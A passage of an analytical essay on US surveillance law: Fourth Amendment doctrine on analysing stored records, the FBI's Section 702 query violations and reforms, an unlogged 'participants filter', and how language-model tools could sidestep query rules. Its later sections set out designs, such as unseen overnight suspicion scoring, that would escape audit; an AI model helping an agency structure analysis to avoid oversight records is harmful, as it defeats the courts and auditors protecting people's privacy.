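In *Chatrie*, Kagan in effect accepted the objection and used it against the government. She asked whether, if six hours of location data were unprotected, an officer could request 6 a.m. to noon and then start again at 12:30, and whether state and federal investigators would get six hours each. She avoided these problems by protecting even a brief period of phone location data. Duration still matters for other kinds of surveillance, but it largely no longer matters for phone locations demanded from a company.

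Another of Kerr's objections concerns which records count, and *Chatrie* did little to resolve it. Alito asked whether police now need a warrant for someone's Amazon purchases, Google searches or Venmo payments. These can be as revealing as a map of the person's movements, and a debit card is about as hard to live without as a phone. The Court's two tests, how revealing the records are and whether the person truly shared them, could be read to cover all of these. But the majority framed its holding around phone location and did not overrule *Miller*. Meanwhile, lower courts are reaching their own answers. Fallon, a lawyer at the firm Robinson+Cole, reports that Pennsylvania's supreme court decided in 2025 that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google search records.

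In a longer 2012 article, Kerr also asked how courts should group pieces of surveillance. If one agency holds Pruitt's locations, another her card purchases and a third her emails to the shipping agent, a mosaic might form when the last agency gets its piece, when somebody joins the files, or only when somebody reads them together. It might never form if courts judge each agency separately. The Baltimore majority was willing to consider several police systems together, although they all served one police department. Bankston and Soltani's tenfold rule would avoid the problem because it compares the cost of techniques, so courts would not have to decide which records belong together, but courts have not adopted it.

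The grouping objection matters most for language models, because they make it easy to join and read separate records. *Chatrie* may have made a solution less likely. *Maynard* treated the combining of records as the harm, so enough individually harmless records could add up to a search. Kagan's approach protects a particular kind of record in any quantity, even a minute's worth. This gives a person stronger protection for her phone's location, but it gives courts no obvious reason to treat a large collection of unprotected records differently from a small one.

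### Searching what the government already has

None of this settles whether an agency conducts a new search when it analyses records it already lawfully holds. The usual answer is that it does not. For example, police who lawfully took a man's fingerprints in March can compare them with prints from a burglary in June without a judge's approval. On this view, the intrusion happened when the government obtained the information, and further analysis is not another intrusion, even with better software.

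There are exceptions. In *Riley v. California* (2014), the Supreme Court held that officers who lawfully take a phone from someone they arrest still need a warrant to search it. A warrant to search for one thing also does not allow officers to search for another. In *Maryland v. King* (2013), the Court approved collecting DNA from people under arrest partly because state law regulated how the police could use the records. Rules on how records are used can therefore help make a collection programme constitutional, but the lack of such rules does not make analysis a search.

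The main challenge to the usual answer comes from the case of Agron Hasbajrami, a lawful permanent resident. Agents arrested him in September 2011 as he tried to board a flight to Turkey, on his way to Pakistan. He pleaded guilty to attempting to support terrorists and was sentenced to 15 years in prison. The government revealed only afterward that some of its evidence derived from emails collected without a warrant under Section 702. The judge let him withdraw the plea but refused to exclude the evidence. Hasbajrami pleaded guilty again, this time keeping his right to appeal.

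In 2019 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, held that the government could lawfully collect a defendant's emails to a foreign target without a warrant, even though it would have needed one to target him directly. But the court thought that querying the stored emails for information about him should count as a separate Fourth Amendment event, which had to be reasonable in itself.

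The Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* (2026) reports that the judges took *Riley* to show that lawful possession does not always permit a search. They worried that a programme as large as Section 702, with its contents stored for later use by domestic police, starts to look like a dragnet. Queries of it would then resemble a general warrant, the open-ended licence to search that the Fourth Amendment was meant to end. A query also lets the government focus on a known American whom it could not lawfully have targeted for collection at that time.

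The judges drew a distinction that is less helpful to critics of bulk analysis. They thought an FBI agent searching the bureau's own lawfully gathered files was arguably doing traditional police work, but that searching a much larger store built by other agencies for foreign intelligence raised harder questions. Under that distinction, a model reading an agency's own files would be the easier case, however many files there were.

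The appeals court sent the case back because it knew too little about the queries. In December 2024 the district court held that a query using a term tied to a US person presumptively requires a warrant. It reasoned that the government could otherwise build a repository of Americans' communications and search it on demand.

The government invoked an exception for foreign intelligence. Under earlier rulings, that exception applies when surveillance has a purpose beyond ordinary law enforcement and a warrant would probably get in the way of urgent work. The judge agreed that the queries had such a purpose but rejected the claim of urgency, since they had stretched over many months and the government could not explain how a warrant would have hindered it. She also found the queries unreasonable even without a warrant requirement. She still refused to exclude the evidence against Hasbajrami,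 because the agents had followed court-approved procedures in 2011, long before they could have known that they needed a warrant. His second appeal was pending in March 2026.

The FISA Court, by contrast, held in 2024 that the government needs no warrant to query Section 702 data for US persons, because the government's targeting, minimization and querying procedures, taken together, are consistent with the Fourth Amendment. According to the Congressional Research Service, the only earlier court to rule on such queries had found that they were not a separate search.

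The FISA Court's position is defensible. If an analyst may lawfully read an intercepted email while going through a foreign target's correspondence, it seems odd to require a warrant for him to find the same email by searching for a name. The counterargument is that he would never have read all the correspondence, so he sees Pruitt's message only because he searched for it. This is convincing as long as people have time to read only some of what is collected. It is less convincing once a model can read everything, but that also makes the Second Circuit's concern about a dragnet more serious.

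Like the agencies' query rules, the district court's rule covers only searches that use a term tied to a US person, so it does not address a model that scans the whole store without one. A judge who followed the Second Circuit's reasoning might well call that scan a search, and a more serious one than a query, but neither court's ruling settles that question.

In his *Chatrie* opinion, Gorsuch defined a search as looking something over in order to find something, and he counted both Google's examination of Chatrie's data and the officers' later one as searches. If the Court adopted that definition, analysis could be a search in its own right, at least where the records were a person's own property. No other justice joined him, and he might not extend the idea to a broker's file about Pruitt, since she can't edit or delete it.

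### What remains unrestricted

The table shows where a federal agency needs a warrant for records about someone like Pruitt, leaving emergencies aside.

| Record | Warrant to obtain it? | Separate warrant to analyse it later? |
|---|---|---|
| Phone locations demanded from a company | Generally yes | Usually no, within the scope of the first warrant |
| Phone locations bought from a broker | No Supreme Court ruling; agencies buy without one | No |
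| Bank and card records | No | No |
| Numbers she dialled | No | No |
| Public posts | No | No |
| Her emails with a foreign Section 702 target | No | For queries about her, yes according to one district court, no according to the FISA Court |

Under the Supreme Court's reading of the Fourth Amendment so far, an agency that lawfully holds records of Pruitt's purchases, dialled numbers and public posts can combine them, have a model read the result, and score her as a possible smuggler. It can do the same to a million other people without suspecting any of them. It can also add the location data it bought, unless a court extends *Chatrie* to data the government buys. Her intercepted emails are the only records with a serious chance of needing a separate warrant, mainly in one region and for one kind of search.

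Other law narrows this a little. The Constitution limits the government's power to single people out for their religion or politics, and the Privacy Act of 1974 limits how federal agencies keep and share files on Americans, with wide exceptions for law enforcement and intelligence. Neither requires an agency to get a judge's approval before using a model to analyze the files.

The government tends to face fewer constitutional limits on analysing records when it acquired them with less judicial supervision, which is a rather perverse result. When police obtain data with a warrant, the warrant sets a scope and reading beyond it can be unlawful, but no such scope applies to data that an agency buys.

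Courts could change this, and Kagan's warning in *Chatrie* about a "virtual panopticon" would help anyone who asked them to. But these questions usually reach a judge when a defendant tries to keep evidence out of a trial. Pruitt would have no trial if the analysis led only to a longer interview at the airport, and to sue, she would first have to show that the analysis had happened. Even Hasbajrami, who was facing 15 years in prison, learned that Section 702 surveillance was used in his case only because the government told him after he had been sentenced.

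## The FBI's improper searches of Section 702 data, 2016 to 2025

The courts have mostly let the agencies' own procedures govern searches of stored Section 702 data. Those procedures protect someone like Joan Pruitt only if agents follow them, and for about five years the FBI broke them on a large scale. Its compliance then improved sharply, although the standard for a lawful search had hardly changed. The FBI's record is therefore unusually good evidence of what makes a rule on the use of collected data work.

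The FBI receives the communications of only about 3% of the programme's targets, those relevant to a full national security investigation it already has open. But it is a domestic police force with offices across the country, and PCLOB counted 119,383 FBI searches for US persons in 2022, compared with 4,684 by the National Security Agency (NSA), the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center combined.

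### Three conditions for a search

Congress ordered a review of how well the FBI met the standard for queries. The resulting report, the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025), labels the standard's three conditions: the search must seek foreign intelligence (purpose), specific facts must make it reasonably likely to find some (justification), and the search term must avoid unnecessary material (design).

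Suppose an FBI agent in Cleveland is investigating the shipping agent in Izmir and wants to search for Pruitt's email address. His purpose is proper if he wants to know whether missile parts are moving through Ohio, but not if he only wants to know whether she pays her customs duties. To justify the search, he could cite her emails about the late container and a report that the smugglers hide parts in furniture. The emails alone would probably not be enough, since furniture importers write to shipping agents in the normal course of business. A well-designed search would use her full address and cover only the files of that investigation, because searching every file for "Pruitt" would also return strangers' communications.

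If an FBI employee mistypes an address, the search fails the justification test because he has no facts about whoever uses the address he typed. Auditors count these mistakes as violations, so the compliance figures include typing errors.

### Batches of thousands

Lawyers in the Justice Department's National Security Division (NSD) audit the FBI's searches and report violations to the FISA Court. They found no significant problems in the programme's first years, but violations rose from about 2016. NSD blamed many of them on "fundamental misunderstandings" of the search standard. FBI staff searched for whole groups of people for a shared reason, such as checking for derogatory information, without asking whether the facts justified searching for each person.

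The FBI's software made this easy. A batch query runs many search terms together under one justification, which can be sensible. PCLOB's staff give the example of a terrorist's phone, found on a foreign battlefield, with fifty numbers in its contact list. An analyst can check them all in one batch.

In March 2017 the FBI searched intercepted foreign communications for more than 70,000 email addresses, phone numbers and other identifiers, according to The National Interest's *Declassified Court Papers* (2019), which cites the Wall Street Journal. The search was part of a security review of people with access to FBI buildings, so the bureau was looking for its own employees. An intelligence agency has good reason to vet its staff, but that doesn't give it a specific reason to expect foreign intelligence about each of them.

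In October 2018 Judge James Boasberg of the FISA Court ruled that the FBI's procedures, as carried out, violated both the statute and the Fourth Amendment. The court approved most of the government's submission that year, according to *Release of Documents Related to the 2018 FISA Section 702 Certifications*, an official summary from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. It objected to the FBI's repeated improper searches and poor records of searches for US persons.

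Unlike the other three agencies, the FBI did not require staff to write down why a search for a US person was likely to find foreign intelligence, which made its searches harder to audit. Outside lawyers advising the court proposed that agents write down their reasons before looking at the results. Lawfare reported that the government had resisted such documentation and offered instead to have FBI lawyers approve certain batch queries before anyone read the results.

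It then sought review from a higher court. emptywheel's *The Latest Stinky 702 Opinion Bodes Poorly for the Next One* (2020), a post on a national security blog, reports that the same kinds of violation continued while that review was pending. One mass query covered 16,000 Americans and produced seven leads, or about one for every 2,300 people. The standard requires a reason to expect results from each search, even if the leads are useful, and a yield that low suggests that the FBI had no such reason for nearly all of them.

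### Protesters, donors and members of Congress

The FBI began requiring written reasons in 2019, but the first version of the requirement let agents pick a reason from a menu, and serious violations continued. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General lists several from 2020 and 2021. FBI staff ran a batch query on people arrested during the protests of summer 2020, and searched for people suspected of involvement in the 6 January 2021 attack on the Capitol. They also searched for members of Congress and for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The Brennan Center also lists searches for a congressional chief of staff, government officials, political commentators and journalists.

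The people who ran these searches sometimes had a reason that sounded relevant. The Cato Institute quotes an April 2022 FISA Court opinion in which the analyst who searched for the donors said the campaign was a target of foreign influence. Another FBI employee searched for 13 Capitol suspects to see whether they had foreign ties. A third ran 23,132 searches for signs of foreign influence, although nothing indicated that the search terms were connected to it. Foreign influence on an election is a proper subject for intelligence work, but suspicion about a campaign does not show that each of its donors is involved.

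The government published the opinion, with redactions, in May 2023, as ODNI's *Release of Documents Related to the 2021 FISA Section 702 Certification* (2023) records. News coverage put the number of improper searches at more than 278,000. That figure probably overstates the number of separate bad decisions because, according to PCLOB's staff, if two of the fifty numbers in a batch fail the standard, auditors count all fifty as violations. It may also miss some violations, because at the time NSD reviewed only a sample of searches from selected field offices. The total is a poor measure of how many people the FBI had wronged, but it shows that the bureau had little control over large searches.

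### Why the violations spread

The FBI and the lawyers who audited it disagreed about what the standard meant. The court noticed this in 2018, and in September 2021 it still considered the FBI's reading "unreasonably lenient". The disagreement limited how much training could help.

Default settings caused many other violations. FBI staff often searched several databases at once, and the software included Section 702 data unless they opted out. As a result, someone looking up a suspect in an ordinary case could search intercepted foreign communications without realising it. Witnesses told the inspector general that the FBI had chosen the default so that staff would be less likely to miss a threat.

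With batch queries, a single misunderstanding of the standard could cause thousands of violations instead of one, as it did for the analyst with the donor list. NSD found tens of thousands of improper queries from batches run between 2019 and 2021.

Large batches also introduced errors into the records. In 2021 NSD found more than 60,000 searches with the wrong US-person label. In over 90% of them, the FBI had failed to label a US person as one, so the search could lack the extra protections that US persons are due.

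### The court order the FBI never requested

Until 2024 the FBI, unlike the other agencies, could also search Section 702 data purely for evidence of a crime. In 2018 Congress required agents, except in an emergency, to get an order from the FISA Court before reading the results of a search for a US person in a criminal investigation unrelated to national security.

As of September 2023 the FBI had never applied for such an order. The government had reported a handful of cases in which agents needed one and did not get it. The true number may have been higher, because the rule relied on agents to say that a search was only about crime. The FBI once reported that it had run no such searches for US persons over a three-month period, which the court said "strains credulity".

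The Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act (RISAA), which renewed Section 702 in April 2024, replaced the court order with a ban. FBI staff may no longer search solely for evidence of a crime, except to deal with threats of death or serious injury, or to meet legal duties such as giving evidence to a defendant. The FBI's software now blocks any search that a user states is only about crime. If a lawyer approves an exception, technical staff run the search. A user could still give a false reason, but would now have to put it in writing.

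### Testing the reforms

The table lists, for each period, the number of US-person search terms the FBI used and the main changes. Each year runs from December to November.

| Year ending in November | FBI searches for US persons | Main changes during the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 | New internal audit office |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 | Section 702 data excluded by default; lawyers approve batches of 100 or more; free-text reasons |
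| 2022 | 119,383 | Senior approval for politically sensitive searches |
| 2023 | 57,094 | Discipline for careless searches; lawyers approve every batch |
| 2024 | 5,518 | RISAA |
| 2025 | 7,413 | First full year under RISAA |

In the summer of 2021 the FBI changed its systems so that staff had to opt in to searching Section 702 data. PCLOB's staff report that searches for US persons fell by 93% between the first and second halves of that year. That figure overstates the effect of the new setting, because nearly all the searches in the first half came from one user's enormous batches of searches about possible American victims of a Russian cyber threat. The number still fell by 86% between 2020 and 2022, which is a fairer comparison because it leaves out 2021. Other reforms contributed to the drop, but many of the earlier searches had evidently been accidental.

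The FBI took longer to get the written reasons right. In 2021 the court doubted that choosing a reason from a menu counted as a statement of facts. The FBI responded that autumn by requiring staff to explain each search in their own words before reading the results. Some found ways to read the results without giving an explanation, so in September 2023 the FBI began requiring one before the search would run.

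The share of reviewed searches that failed the standard fell from about 9.4% in 2021 to 3.1% in 2022, and to less than 1% in the year after RISAA passed. The inspector general could not separate the effect of written reasons from that of the other reforms, but agreed with NSD that the written reasons had probably helped by making staff think about the standard before searching.

The evidence is strongest for prior approval of batch searches. The FBI committed tens of thousands of violations between 2019 and 2021. After lawyers began approving every batch in September 2023, NSD found only two batch searches that failed the standard. The FBI also ran far fewer batches, approving 51 in the spring of 2022 and none in the winter of 2023 to 2024.

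Searches for politicians, political organisations and journalists need approval from the FBI's deputy director. Paul Abbate, who held the post until January 2025, told the inspector general that he had turned down several requests, some because of "optics" and others because the FBI could get the information less intrusively. Nobody can check this, because the FBI keeps no record of the requests it rejects. The inspector general recommended that it start keeping one. The FBI replied that this would take extra resources without protecting anyone's privacy, and the inspector general suggested using a spreadsheet to record the rejections.

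RISAA wrote most of these rules into law and extended some of them. A supervisor or lawyer must now approve every search for a US person in advance, except in some emergencies, and the FBI has so far allowed only lawyers to give that approval. The act also requires the Justice Department to audit each of these searches within 180 days. In practice, an FBI auditor and an NSD lawyer both check them using weekly logs.

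The FBI introduced discipline for careless searches in June 2023, after members of Congress asked what happened to staff who broke the rules. Employees who make a negligent search lose access to the data until they retrain, and after a third within two years they can lose it altogether. By November 2024 the bureau had decided more than 800 cases and found negligence in only six. In one of the six, an employee had labelled an American as a foreigner to avoid writing a reason for the search. The FBI referred one other employee for possible intentional or reckless misconduct. The penalties were mild, but cases could take months, and some staff called the consequences "FISA jail".

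### What 98.5% compliance means

According to PCLOB staff, 98.5% of the FBI's searches for US persons between April and November 2024 followed the rules. Over the year to April 2025, NSD found 127 violations in 9,089 searches, a compliance rate of 98.6%. ODNI's more recent *Section 702 by the Numbers* (2026) gives a rate of 98.9%.

Most of the remaining violations were minor. Sixty-eight of the 127 failed the query standard, 37 of them because of typing errors and 13 because the user left out a limit, such as confining the search to one type of case. Only 18 searches, or 0.2% of the total, lacked enough facts to justify them. Nearly all of the other 59 met the standard but broke another rule, usually because the user had not obtained approval.

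These figures cover only searches that the FBI labelled as being for US persons. NSD also reviewed 10,667 searches labelled as being for foreigners and found that 64 were for US persons. Most of those 64 lacked the required approval. The error rate was low, but these mistakes are a reason to check the labels too.

A search can also be compliant without finding anything, because the FBI needs only an adequate reason to run it. According to ODNI, well under half of searches for US persons return any Section 702 information. Of the 7,413 searches in 2025, 3,934 concerned the target or subject of an investigation and 786 concerned victims, which leaves about 2,700 in neither group. Some were presumably for people like Pruitt, who come to the FBI's attention because of whom they write to. A search for her could meet the standard even though she had done nothing wrong.

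### Fewer searches, but more of the riskiest kinds

The FBI's searches for US persons reached their lowest point in 2024 and then rose by about a third. Three especially risky kinds of search grew much faster:

| Kind of search | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive, such as for politicians, journalists or religious leaders | 227 | 839 |
| Run as part of a batch | 673 | 3,486 |
| For evidence of a crime only | 114 | 1,081 |

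Part of the growth is less alarming than it looks. The 2025 figure for crime-only searches may count some terms more than once, because the FBI runs most of those searches as batches and the same searches can appear in two rows. The FBI also says it had more evidence to hand over in court cases that year. The Justice Department has found no improper crime-only search since RISAA passed.

The rise in sensitive searches is harder to judge. The FBI told PCLOB that it had not formally studied the reasons but thought the likely ones were "significant operational need" and staff becoming more familiar with the rules. The FBI also changed deputy directors in March 2025, when Dan Bongino took over. He declined an interview with the inspector general, but one witness said he seemed at first to be following Abbate's approach. The rise may reflect more good requests or easier approval, and a record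 of rejected requests would help show which.

PCLOB's staff view the reforms favourably overall. They think the new rules are deterring unnecessary searches, and they interpret the growth in batch searches as a sign that the FBI is working more efficiently under a lawyer's supervision. The low violation rate gives some support to their view. However, they published the report without a vote by the board, which had no quorum, and they accept that RISAA is too recent to assess fully.

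The DOJ Office of the Inspector General agrees that the widespread violations appear to have stopped, but would not conclude from one year of data that they have ended completely. This caution is justified because the FBI had adopted reforms in 2019 with the FISA Court's approval and then searched for the campaign donors. The inspector general also relied on NSD's judgements of whether searches were lawful, without rechecking them.

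Some officials worry that the FBI now searches too little. Witnesses told the inspector general that some staff may have decided the "juice is not worth the squeeze" because of the paperwork and audits, especially when so many searches find nothing.

The evidence for this worry is thin, though the worry is reasonable. None of the witnesses who run searches said they were reluctant themselves, only that they had heard of colleagues who were. The inspector general's report does not identify a threat that the FBI missed because somebody skipped a search, but that is not very reassuring, because such a failure would be hard to detect. Still, much of the decline in searches came from removing accidental searches and large batches, which is what the reforms were meant to do.

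### Friction, records and outside audit

The query standard barely changed while compliance improved, so better wording can't explain much of the improvement. Most of it seems to have come from making careless searches harder to run and easier to find afterwards.

Requiring extra steps did the most to reduce the number of searches. Agents who had to opt in, explain their reasons in writing and consult a lawyer stopped running many searches that had once taken no effort. But such steps discourage good searches as well as bad ones, and agents get used to them or find ways around them, as some did with the written reasons. The rise in batch searches in 2025 may be an early sign that agents are getting used to the steps, if the FBI is right that staff are growing more familiar with the rules.

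Records let others check whether a search was justified. Before 2019, an auditor who found a search for Pruitt might have had to ask the agent months later why he ran it. If the agent has written down a reason, the auditor can compare it with the case file. The FBI's refusal to log rejected requests leaves a similar gap in the oversight of sensitive searches.

Outside audits led to most of the other reforms. The FISA Court pressed for written reasons, and Justice Department leaders ordered the opt-in setting and the approval rule for sensitive searches. The FBI voluntarily adopted lawyer approval for batch searches, but only after NSD had repeatedly found violations. NSD belongs to the same department as the FBI, so it is not fully independent, but it reports to a court that can reject the bureau's procedures.

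Parts of that system are fragile. In 2025 the FBI moved its internal audit office into another division and removed the senior post that led it. The office had more than a dozen vacancies during the inspector general's review. RISAA, as passed, required the Justice Department to audit every search, but only until April 2026, and Section 702 lapsed that June. The inspector general urged NSD to keep checking every search whether or not the law required it.

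An AI company's refusal can slow an agency down, but it rarely brings the other two protections, which are logs to inspect and a court to report to. A company that cannot see how an agency uses its model has neither. The Justice Department's National Security Division has both, but its lawyers can check only the searches that the FBI's software records, and until 2025 one function in the bureau's main system ran searches without counting them.

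## Filter tools that escaped the rules on searches

The uncounted searches came from the "participants filter", a feature of the FBI's main system for storing and searching Section 702 data. Using it was much like sorting an inbox by sender. The FBI had used the filter since 2014, four years before Congress first defined a query in law, and did not think of it as a search.

### One click instead of a search

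Suppose an FBI analyst searches for the email address of the shipping agent in Izmir. He needs a proper purpose and a factual basis, but he does not have to write down his reason or ask a lawyer first, because the shipping agent is a foreigner. The system returns 3,000 messages. He opens a drop-down menu that lists everyone who has been in touch with the target and how often each person appears. He selects Joan Pruitt, who appears 41 times, and reads her messages.

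If he had typed Pruitt's address into the search box after the 2024 reforms, he would have had to label her a US person, write down his reason and get a lawyer's approval, and auditors would have checked the search afterwards. Selecting her from the filter's menu triggered none of this. According to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General, the system did not record that anyone had used the filter.

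The Justice Department lawyers who audit the FBI's searches cannot log in to the system. They noticed the filter in August 2024, while reviewing a field office, and told the FISA Court, which ordered the government to report back. On 7 February 2025 they reported that selecting a participant ran a new query, with that person's account as the search term, rather than just sorting the earlier results. The FBI switched the filter off that month, rebuilt it so that each use counts as a query and brings up the usual prompts, and restored it later in 2025 with the lawyers' agreement.

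The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *2025 Section 702 Certification ABC Memorandum Opinion* (2025), dated 18 March, describes the problem but approves the agencies' procedures. The FBI had promised to explain how the filter would follow the rules if it ever came back into use.

PCLOB's staff explain that the lawyers based their conclusion on how the system was built. A filter that hid the other messages on the screen might not have counted as a query, although the analyst would have read the same emails.

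### What the missing searches do to the figures

PCLOB's staff think the filter posed little risk to privacy because, except in rare cases, everything it showed was already in the results of the first search. The Justice Department's lawyers similarly thought that if the first search was proper, "most, but not necessarily all" of the filter searches probably met the query standard too.

This argument is persuasive when the first search returns 40 messages, since the analyst would probably have read Pruitt's anyway, but less so when it returns 3,000 and he would have given up after 50. Taken strictly, it would also exempt every query from the rules, because every query returns a subset of messages that the government already holds. The rules exist because picking out one American's messages is an intrusion in itself. The filter also let an analyst reach an American's messages by searching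 a foreigner's address, which needed no approval.

The Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026) argues that the FBI's count of searches for 2024 is incomplete, that the true number is "likely unknowable", and that nobody should take the reported compliance rates at face value.

The center is right about the gap, which could be large. The Justice Department's lawyers think the filter probably produced searches for US persons. Any such search after the 2024 reforms would have broken the rules on approval, written reasons and records, even if the analyst had excellent grounds for it. The 98.6% compliance rate for the year to April 2025 covers only the 9,089 searches that the system recorded. If analysts had also used the filter on Americans 1,000 times that year, the rate would have been 88.8%. The real number of uses is unknown and could be much lower or higher.

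The center goes too far when it calls this an evasion of the 2024 law. Nothing public suggests that analysts used the filter to dodge the rules, and the FBI had never classed it as a search. The Justice Department also found no sign that anybody had used it to look up politicians or investigate ordinary crimes, although that is only mildly reassuring without records.

The filter probably doesn't explain the long fall in FBI searches either. The bureau had the filter the whole time, so the early counts are too low as well. It could account for the drop between 2022 and 2024 only if analysts had switched to it on an enormous scale. Some may have switched, since typed searches became steadily more tedious while the filter stayed easy to use.

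The rise in 2025 is harder to interpret, because some of it could be filter searches that the rebuilt system had begun to count. Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026) describes the letter in which the FBI reported the rise to Congress.

### The classified ruling of March 2026

The FISA Court considered filter tools again on 17 March 2026. Its opinion is classified, so the next three paragraphs rely for its contents on press reports, mostly from the New York Times, and on other people's accounts of those reports.

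The American Prospect (2026) describes unclassified talking points, obtained by the Times, in which the Trump administration told members of Congress that the agencies must "re-engineer" their filter tools to comply with the rules on queries for Americans' information. The Daily Caller News Foundation, also citing the Times, reports that the FBI, the CIA and the NSA are not allowed to use tools that narrow search results to the communications of particular people in contact with foreigners. The Times attributed this to a person familiar with the ruling. Both accounts can be true if the agencies can bring the tools back after changing them, as the FBI did with the participants filter.

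The Brennan Center interprets the coverage to mean that the FBI had been using another, similar filter, apparently with the Justice Department's approval, and that the NSA and CIA had comparable tools. If so, the official counts for 2025 are incomplete at all three agencies. Some indirect support comes from the FBI's own auditors, who in 2025 still classed sorting, "certain filtering" and searching within results as steps an analyst takes after a query, not as queries. It is not known whether the court had those functions in mind.

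The Justice Department appealed the ruling in April, according to GDELT Cloud's *DOJ appeals court ruling limiting federal use of spy tool* (2026), an automated summary of a Times report. No outcome has been publicly reported.

PCLOB's staff published their reassuring view of the participants filter on 2 April, sixteen days after the ruling. But they were assessing the procedures the court approved in 2025, so their view does not answer the newer concerns. If the press accounts are accurate, the court took the narrowing of a set of results more seriously than the staff did.

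By law, the government must publish significant FISA Court opinions, with redactions, within 180 days. ODNI (2025) met this deadline for the previous year's opinion, releasing it 178 days after the court issued it. The government missed the deadline for this opinion, which was 13 September 2026. On 29 October, Laperruque (2026), in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, accused the administration of breaking the law to conceal its misconduct. The opinion had still not appeared in early December.

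Nextgov/FCW's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026) quoted Kia Hamadanchy of the American Civil Liberties Union, who complained in April that "the public only finds out after the fact", and eight months later the public still knew only the outline.

### Software that reads without being asked

The participants filter required someone to click on a name, but the FISA Court has also considered software that processes stored messages without a person operating it. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, a note in the Texas Law Review, describes the two main rulings.

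In 2023 the NSA excluded "processing" from its definition of a query. Processing covers any automatic step that identifies, labels or organises messages. A step no longer counts as processing when the software shows the information to a person or makes "affirmative use" of it for investigation, intelligence analysis or prevention. The court approved the change, reasoning that a query is essentially an act of retrieval and that privacy is harmed when someone inspects or uses a message, not when a machine prepares it for searching. In 2024 the court approved a CIA system that processes data as it arrives but returns results only when an analyst chooses to query it.

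The note suggests that these tools resemble a search engine with a language model inside. The model would convert each message into an embedding as it came in, before anyone entered a query. This is an educated guess, because the government has redacted the descriptions, and it fits poorly with Representative Jim Himes's statement that the programme does not use AI to analyse what it collects.

The note proposes "human observability" as the test. Under this test, software deserves close legal scrutiny if it makes private information visible to people, but needs no extra scrutiny if it is only a step towards a search that a person starts. The test is attractive because an index that nobody consults reveals nothing about Pruitt's container, and good sorting could keep her messages from being read by mistake.

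But labels can have effects even if nobody looks at them. Until October 2024, the FBI's system ran an automatic alert that marked stored items as empty. Some were not empty, such as emails with nothing in the body but information in the header. The bureau's deletion software could treat any marked item as reviewed, so it may have kept some past the usual five-year limit. The FBI cannot tell which marks the alert made. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court thought the harm was probably slight because such items contained so little. A model that labelled every message could cause the same mistake on a much larger scale.

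The same 2025 opinion describes an NSA system that automatically searches Section 702 data for identifiers the agency is monitoring under Executive Order 12333, which governs surveillance abroad that the act does not cover. Nobody had confirmed that these searches met the query standard. The government warned that suspending them "would significantly degrade" the agency's intelligence reports, and later concluded that they were compliant. The judge was not fully convinced and asked whether any of the identifiers might belong to US persons.

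He also ordered the government to report promptly if the NSA dropped its rule that a human analyst must review Section 702 information before the agency shares it. That rule does not limit what a model may read before the agency shares a report.

### Three instructions to a model

In *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*, Patel (2026) argues that using language models for this work erodes the rules that protect Americans' civil liberties. How far she is right depends on what an analyst asks the model to do.

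"Find Joan Pruitt's messages" is a query with her name as the search term, much like the internet search to which the Congressional Research Service compares querying. The analyst should not be able to escape the rules by asking instead for "the Ohio furniture importer who writes to the shipping agent." The participants filter ran a query even though nobody typed anything into it, because the system used the person's account as the term. A model that identifies the importer and retrieves her emails does much the same.

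Keeping a proper record is difficult. The FBI's software prompts the user to say whether a term belongs to a US person, but an analyst who types a description may not know. The auditor would then see the phrase in the log but not whose messages came back.

"Summarise the shipping agent's contacts" is less clear. It begins with an ordinary query for a foreign target. The model then goes through the 3,000 messages and writes a paragraph on each of his sixty correspondents, including Pruitt. Government lawyers could reasonably call this a new way of displaying results the analyst was already entitled to read. But the analyst would get much the same result by clicking on all sixty names in the participants filter and taking notes.

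The answer may depend on how the software processes the messages. A model working as an agent might run a separate search for each correspondent, using the person's account as the term. One instruction would then produce sixty queries, and each one that used an American's account would need the extra safeguards. A model that took in all 3,000 messages at once would use no new terms, so under the Justice Department's reasoning about the participants filter, it might make no further queries. Pruitt's paragraph could be identical in both cases. A rule that depends on this difference protects her more or less by accident and gives an agency a reason to choose the design with less paperwork.

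The March 2026 ruling may have closed part of this gap. If the court applied the query rules to every tool that narrows results to particular people, a follow-up such as "tell me more about the woman in Ohio" would almost certainly count as a query, but the original summary might not, since it covers everybody.

An instruction such as "Flag anyone who seems suspicious" names no one and follows no earlier query. The model reads all the stored data and gives the analyst a list. Because the analyst sees the results, the NSA's exemption for processing doesn't apply, but that doesn't automatically make the instruction a query, since "suspicious" is hardly a search term in the way that a phone number is. A court would probably stretch the definition of a query to cover it, because otherwise the broadest possible search would escape the rules that apply to narrower ones.

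If the instruction is treated as a query, it should fail the rules on searches. The analyst has no specific facts that make each person's messages likely to contain foreign intelligence, and he has not tailored the search. The FBI's old batch queries failed for similar reasons, even though they covered far fewer people.

An agency could try splitting the job in two. Overnight, the model gives every message a suspicion score that nobody sees. In the morning, an analyst searches for the messages with the highest scores. The overnight work looks like labelling, which the NSA may do as processing. The morning search is a query, but it uses a score rather than an American's name as the search term, so the extra safeguards for US persons would not clearly apply. Before that search, the model has already rated how suspicious each message is, which is the judgement that matters most to Pruitt.

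The best objection to this scheme is that scoring people for suspicion is already intelligence analysis, and therefore an affirmative use of their messages. This seems the better reading of the 2023 ruling because, according to the Texas Law Review note, the court was equally concerned whether a person or an algorithm inspected the retrieved messages. No public decision has tested this objection.

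Counting queries by what a model shows, instead of the terms it uses, would give more consistent results. Each American identified in a summary would count as one query. An analyst might then need a dozen approvals for one summary, which the agencies would call unworkable. A simpler method would be to mask Americans' names, as the agencies already do in many finished reports. Software could hide Pruitt's name until the analyst had a reason to see it and permission to do so. This would not stop the model from reading her emails, and a well-informed analyst might guess who she was, but revealing her name would require a decision and leave a record.

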